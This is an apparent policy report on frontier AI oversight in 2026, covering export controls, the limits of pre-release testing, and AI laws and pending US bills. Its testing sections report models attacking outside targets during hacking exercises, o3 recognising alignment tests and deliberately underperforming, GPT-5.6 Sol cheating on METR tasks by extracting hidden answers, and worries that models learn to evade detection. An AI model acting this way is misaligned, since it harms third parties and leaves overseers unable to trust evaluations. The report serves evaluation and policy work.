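Lutnick's wording suggests that his department gave approval, since he wrote that it had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). While the controls lasted, Anthropic also needed a licence to provide the models to foreigners. The government still helps choose some users, because Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier of cyber access together with officials.

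Approval before release means that a developer must wait for permission. The government did not stop Anthropic from putting Fable 5 on sale and intervened only after learning of a jailbreak, which is closer to a power of recall. GPT-5.6 is a better example of approval, because the government influenced who got the model before the public launch. But that is a single case from before the framework existed, and OpenAI agreed to a request.

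The later releases are harder to interpret. OpenAI says it decided itself to release GPT-6 Astra and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then went on broad commercial sale. These decisions are evidence that officials do not routinely determine what goes on sale. They do not rule out private approval, because a company can make its own decision and still wait for officials to signal approval before announcing it.

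The evidence therefore shows only that the administration approved the return of two models and restricted the launch of a third in June 2026, which is less than the newsletter claims. It is unclear whether the administration has approved each major release since then, partly because the framework is unpublished. Publishing the date of each request and the developer's response would settle much of the question without revealing what any model can do.

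The government's legal power to intervene is clearer than its routine for using it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. For that to be true, officials must already have some power to intervene, and the export order shows one form it can take. The power's reach is uneven, since the order covered foreign nationals and shut out Americans only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could comply with a similar order and keep selling the model to Americans.

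The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply with the June order. Fear of another suspension may persuade developers to accept early reviews, or make them reluctant to report a jailbreak that officials could use to justify one. A developer can refuse a voluntary review without breaking the June order, but until officials explain when they will use export controls, it cannot know what consequences a refusal would have.

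## How much can a test before release show?

Testers may want to know three things about a model before its release: what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Each needs a different kind of test. Testers measure ability by switching the safeguards off and helping the model as much as they can. They check the safeguards by switching them on and attacking them. They study behaviour by giving the model an ordinary task with an opportunity to misbehave and observing what it does.

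A good result in one kind of test is weak evidence that a model will do well in others. Four outside companies found no serious jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI still rated the model's hacking ability Critical, and the evidence on its behaviour is mixed. Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's test modelled on the Hugging Face breach. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of simulated hacking exercises.

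During a test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The UK AISI researchers then wrote 100 simulated exercises, each with a defined target, and counted how often eight models tried to attack somebody else. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%.

GPT-5.5 never did, but when it held back, its written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. Its clean score may therefore reflect weak hacking skills more than good judgement, and a more capable model with the same inclinations would probably do worse.

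Watching a model work is a much better test than asking about its intentions. In a reconstruction of the July incident, the researchers edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real outsider. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the notes explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

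### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task ten times in a row. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 26%, so the test rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit at the same confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Result | True success rates that remain possible at 95% confidence |
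|---|---|
| 0 successes in 10 runs | Up to 26% |
| 0 in 30 | Up to 10% |
| 0 in 299 | Up to 1% |
| 0 in 2,995 | Up to 0.1% |
| 3 in 10 | About 7% to 65% |
| 6 in 10 | About 26% to 88% |

The last two rows match the results of the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview in The Last Ones, and their ranges overlap from 26% to 65%.

One genuine success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes. If the model instead fails all 299 attempts in a test, its true success rate could still be 1%. That rate may be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

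Long tasks make large samples hard to collect. A tester repeating UK AISI's 42.6-hour test of GPT-6 Astra one run at a time could finish only 16 runs in the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, assuming failures take as long as successes. Even if all 16 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%. To finish 299 runs in that time, the tester would have to do 19 at a time. At $429 a run, the median cost UK AISI reported for Astra on its hardest cyber range, the 299 runs would cost about $128,000.

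A government can manage that for one task, but a full assessment needs many tasks. Testers often have less time and access than this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers had only days with a model, down from weeks, and that testers often shared one connection with a usage cap. Finishing 299 of these runs in one week would take 100 copies running at once.

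Short automated tests are much cheaper to repeat, but some dangers are too rare for them to catch reliably as well. Claude models broke into real systems in about one of every 23,500 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in. The calculation also covers only the tasks in the test, however many runs there are, so a model that is harmless in 299 runs of one exercise may still be dangerous in a situation that nobody thought to include.

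### Getting the most out of a model

More runs do not help if every run underestimates what the model can do. Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance from a model, for example by giving it good tools, more time and several attempts. It depends largely on how many tokens the model can use before the test stops.

UK AISI researchers measured this effect by giving models much larger token budgets than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a difficult mathematics benchmark, though the researchers used only 12 of its problems. Larger budgets added just 0.3 points on a software engineering benchmark that already allowed a lot of computing. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the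 limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

Those hacking scores are therefore minimum estimates of what the models could do. Newer models tended to reach higher scores at large token budgets, so a test that keeps the same small budget every year may miss part of the progress. The same model could fall on either side of the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 depending on its token budget, and outsiders do not know what budget the classified benchmark allows.

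A larger budget does not always raise a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that on a second security benchmark the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some of its rivals. Testers can check whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If it has levelled off, they have better grounds for thinking that more tokens would not help, although better tools might.

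### Models that recognise a test

Behaviour tests are also less reliable when a model recognises them. In their September 2025 research on scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved.

OpenAI investigated the origin of this habit in a March 2026 follow-up. During one part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 generated text suggesting it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part of training was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no alignment tests, so a developer can unintentionally produce a model that recognises tests.

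Later training made the results look better but also made them harder to interpret. In one test, which tempts a model to falsify records, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of samples before this training and 0.7% after it. Its written reasoning about who might be checking or grading it also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had become more honest or had stopped writing such reasoning down. Another test included information that a high score would stop o3's release. The released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% for the earlier version.

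Newer models are better at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did best. These figures are close to the most a model could manage, because the researchers asked directly and chose the questions that worked best for each model. A model may not try to identify tests at all while it is working.

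Testers can also make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), four models did little better than chance at distinguishing the institute's test set-up from its staff's real coding sessions. But the researchers used ordinary tasks for this comparison, and a scenario that tempts a model to do something wrong may be easier to recognise. All four models also dated from 2025.

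A model that suspects an alignment test may behave unusually well, while one that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. In the UK AISI exercises, Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were invented, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. The attack rate for Anthropic's models fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the fall to better behaviour.

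They still advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 had given that excuse for attacking a real person.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable measure of how often it notices. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed them without saying so. Testers would have to look inside the model to tell which, and this is one reason Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for more than the ability to send requests. Researchers with access to the internals of some models have suppressed the signals linked to test awareness and seen the models' behaviour change.

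### Cheating and tests that are too easy

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates of the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

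| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

When cheats were counted as failures, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When they were counted as successes, it was far ahead of both. The first method may underestimate Sol, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, while the second credits it with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

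METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. The conclusion may well be right, but it was less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

METR's tasks were also becoming too easy. They took people from a few minutes to about a day, so they could not distinguish a model that can do a week's work from one that can do a month's. Cyber tests have the same problem. The Next Web (2026) reported that the co-founder of one security company said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

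Harder tests can be expensive. One evaluation company told Axios that a client had asked for a benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Details of a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against governments such as North Korea's.

In November METR released a new set of tasks, some much longer and more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. So models still have weaknesses that a test made up of coding tasks would miss. But the title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

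A benchmark can also exaggerate what a model can do, because real work is messier than tasks a computer can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A developer can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

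### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to test whether a model makes people more dangerous is to give it to some people and compare them with others who do not have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

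For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training and a general introduction to AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help but did not test the classifiers.

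Four of the 77 AI users completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

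The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further through almost every stage of the work, even when they did not finish. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help, and very large effects are unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, so high scores on written biology tests may exaggerate how useful a model is in a laboratory.

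The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after it began. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which the participants had not used. The laboratory work alone took almost twice as long as the 30 days the government has with a covered model, and GPT-6 Astra had a successor after 75 days. Results from a trial like this come too late to inform the decision to release the model it studies, but they provide a baseline. A second trial with the same tasks could show whether newer models help participants more.

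### Testing again after release

A model's abilities can also grow after it has passed its tests. The developer may train it further, or someone may connect it to better tools. In the biology trial, models often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues noted that newer specialised tools make far fewer. People also learn to use models more skilfully, and as computing gets cheaper, ordinary users can afford amounts of it that only well-funded testers once could.

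Developers therefore need to repeat the tests when they give a model much better tools or more training. They also need to retest safeguards when someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak, even if the model has not changed. Testers can avoid some repeat testing after small updates by stating how much change their conclusions cover. METR had earlier found that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks, so when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it mainly had to check whether the new model was such an improvement.

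Some tests should come much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the most important point at which to prevent harm, and the Hugging Face breach supports his argument. Earlier access also gives testers more time. METR spent 11 weeks, more than twice the 30-day window, on an investigation at Anthropic that covered unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that pace, a test result goes out of date in about half the time.

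### Decisions that a test can support

Testing before release is still useful despite these weaknesses. A single working attack can reveal a danger and show a developer what to repair, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent did. Short runs, poor tools and small samples are more likely to lead testers to miss a danger than to report a false one, so a result that shows a danger generally deserves more trust than one that shows none. The main exceptions are when cheating is counted as success and when a model misbehaves because it treats the scenario as fictional.

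A worrying result, even an uncertain one, is enough reason to delay a release, strengthen a safeguard or limit the model to vetted users at first. If the tester was wrong, the developer and its customers lose some time, and the developer can lift the restriction.

Tests can also show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, if both get the same tasks and a generous budget. For example, in its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. A developer might reasonably keep its existing protections after such a finding. But if each new model is slightly riskier than the one before, the latest could be much more dangerous than the first even though every model passed its comparison.

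A clean result is much weaker grounds for removing protections. After 2,995 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 daily failures in a product that handles 10 million requests a day. A safety case for a widely used model therefore also needs evidence that monitors will catch failures testers did not see.

Very good behaviour can be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. It thought testers could not check this in an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

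Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and it is the hardest decision to base on such tests because people will eventually use modified versions that the testers did not examine. Testers can retrain a copy to see what the model might become, but they cannot try methods and tools that others will invent later.

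## What do mandatory rules require, and what would the pending bills add?

A binding rule can require a developer to test its model, publish information about it, undergo an outside audit, or wait for official approval. The European Union requires tests. California and New York require disclosure, and Illinois will add audits. China requires something close to approval before a public release. Congress has passed no comparable law, but the bills before it in early December 2026 include versions of all four requirements.

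### The EU's AI Act

Among developers of general-purpose models, the AI Act puts the heaviest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU market. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

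Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and to reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The developer runs the evaluation itself, and no official has to approve the result before the model goes on sale.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills much of this gap. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that refuse have the same duties and must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

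A company that follows the code writes a safety framework, decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and explains its decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The code sets deadlines for first incident reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Much of this resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic do voluntarily in the United States, but in Europe a regulator can ask to see the evidence.

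The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model through an API or its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

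The Commission will mostly use these powers after a release, when it has something to investigate. That works reasonably well for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, but badly for an open-weight model, which nobody can fully recall. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies offer in the EU, so it largely excludes a research model that never leaves an American developer's own servers.

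### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new or modified model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and restrictions, along with the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

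SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back, so a company can comply by writing a weak framework and following it. If it breaks a promise in its framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Outsiders do not normally see those summaries.

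Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws often require actual harm, such as death or injury. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the breach would probably be reportable only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers.

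Two other California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside checks on AI companies. As first drafted, SB 813 let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 created a public register of AI auditors. Neither draft required frontier developers to submit models for testing before release. State Senator Josh Becker has since proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act that would require independent verification and make major developers devote a set share of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

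New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and lawmakers removed that ban in negotiations.

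Illinois's SB 315 goes further than both by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The audits are not tied to releases, so a developer could launch several models between them. If it released models as quickly as GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra, it could launch four or five. Tam describes Connecticut's new law as narrower than the others, with rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

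### China's filing rule

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in the country. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the provider has to wait for officials to accept the filing before launching, so it works much like an approval.

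Technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 describe the assessment. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

These questions mostly concern forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. China has the strictest procedure of the laws described here, but it mainly addresses dangers other than hacking ability. The procedure also applies to services, and the measures have no separate rule for publishing a model's weights, although open-weight releases matter more than services to defenders in other countries.

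### The bills before Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Their Senate majority is short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and both majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. A new AI law will therefore almost certainly need some Republican support.

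**American AI Security Act.** Representatives Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced this bill on 10 November, and it is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. The Commerce Department would define which models the bill covers. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it and again before releasing a substantially modified version.

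The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. MeriTalk reports that the agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. So the bill would cover a model whose only serious danger is biological, which the voluntary framework does not.

The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. This exception protects developers if the agency is understaffed or slow, but it also means that a developer could deploy a dangerous model because the NSA had too many models to review in time.

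Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version of the **FRONTIER Act** on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package.

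The July version divides developers into three groups. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation for continuing assessment. About five companies would be in this top group.

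According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, auditors of the middle group would check only whether a company followed its chosen framework, while verifiers of the largest companies would judge whether their safety practices were adequate. The largest developers would therefore find it harder to pass by setting themselves easy rules.

FRONTIER also defines an incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, even if no one is hurt, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write several of the rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Commerce Secretary could suspend development or deployment of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could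 impose civil or criminal penalties on a company that did not comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It keeps the independent verifiers and the power to block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues noted in their comparison of the three strongest bills. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

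The revision also reverses the bill's treatment of state laws. The July bill would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revised version would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would help California and Illinois keep or strengthen their rules, but it would remove one of the main benefits for industry. Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July bill, had praised it in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* for creating uniform standards instead of separate rules in 50 states.

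Courts or regulators would also have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires an audit every six months but limits it to whether a company follows its own framework, while federal law requires an annual audit of whether the framework is adequate. The state audit would be more frequent but less demanding, and a developer might have to undergo both.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They released a discussion draft in early December but have not formally introduced the bill.

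Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would probably have a stronger claim against the developer.

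Requiring tests before a model is used internally would close a gap in most of the other rules, but it would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which started during a test of the model's hacking ability. A government evaluator running the same test in the same sandbox could have had the same accident. The law would also need security standards for tests run by companies and officials.

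Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills they compare, but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the main testing rules would start in September 2028.

Senator Schiff's **MONITOR Act**, introduced in early December, is the only one of the three bills that would require official approval for every release it covers. Independent verification organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. A public authority would make the approval decision, although private organisations would do most of the technical work.

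Gottheimer says private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government in testing for national security risks. Clearances are a real difficulty for tests based on classified attack methods. The NSA also has limited capacity, so a law that relies on it would still have to provide more staff.

**AI Kill Switch Act.** Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain working methods for suspending them or shutting them down, which could include cutting off users. The bill covers emergencies and does not require testing before release. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June without such a law, so for hosted models the bill's main benefit would be making every developer prepare in advance. Developers cannot build a reliable kill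 switch for a model with public weights, because users can remove it from their copies.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing before any of these sponsors did. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, or pay daily fines. Officials could demand the model's weights, code and training data, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would allow much deeper tests than API access does, but the department would then need to protect the weights to the same standard as the developer. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders to vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan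 moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants government and independent testing, and audits that confirm compliance with federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress itself, and all charters would come up for renewal every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan is a framework and does not yet define "AI company".

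### Anthropic's draft and the power to stop a model

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and accept periodic reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

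Under the draft, the government could block a model only if harm were foreseeable, imminent and very serious, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The harm would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that get out of their developers' control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

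A judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders, a protection Anthropic has reason to want after June. But the threshold is very high for a danger that officials may have to assess within days. If the Fable 5 jailbreak revealed only what weaker models could already do, as Anthropic's tests suggested, the government would probably have lost in court. It might also lose if a model were dangerous but officials had not had time to prove it. FRONTIER's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk" is also demanding, but the bill lets the Commerce Secretary act first.

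The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The law firm summary *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that none of the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

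### Limits on the pace of development

Most of these rules apply to one model at a time. SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, make companies set and stay within limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the computing and other resources that go into them. CAISI could require a certain level of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

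On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. His proposal would also require risk assessments before training or internal use, and let the government block unsafe models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

A waiting period is much easier to enforce than a limit on growth in ability. An inspector can check when a company started using a model for research, if the company keeps honest records. To enforce a limit on ability, CAISI would need a measure that both sides accept, and such a measure is hard to find, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. A limit on computing avoids this problem but doesn't cover improvements from better methods.

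Two other proposals show how far apart legislators are. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. A regulator would have to decide which human abilities count, and some developers could argue that their models don't meet the definition because they fail at a few ordinary tasks.

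### The main rules compared

The FRONTIER entry uses the coverage and penalties from the July version because the full text of the revision had not been published by late November. A dash marks a point that MeriTalk's summary or the comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not settle.

| Rule | Who is covered and what triggers it | Test before release, and by whom | Who can block a model | What is published | Penalty |
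|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Developers that choose to take part, for models above a classified cyber threshold | Optional, by the government, for up to 30 days | Nobody | Nothing required | None |
| EU AI Act | Models offered in the EU that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or that the Commission designates | Required, by the developer | The Commission, usually after release | A summary of the training data | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
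| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | No state test; the developer follows its own framework | Nobody | Safety framework and a report on each model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | No state test | Nobody | Safety framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
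| China's interim measures | Public AI services that could influence opinion | Required, by the provider, with official review | The Cyberspace Administration | Lists of accepted services | Warnings, correction orders or suspension |
| American AI Security Act | Models that the Commerce Department defines, at first release or after a substantial change | Required, by the NSA, for 30 to 60 days | The NSA in most cases, unless it misses its deadline | – | – |
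| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | Continuing assessment of the largest developers by licensed verifiers | The Commerce Secretary | Reports on models and safety frameworks | Civil or criminal penalties |
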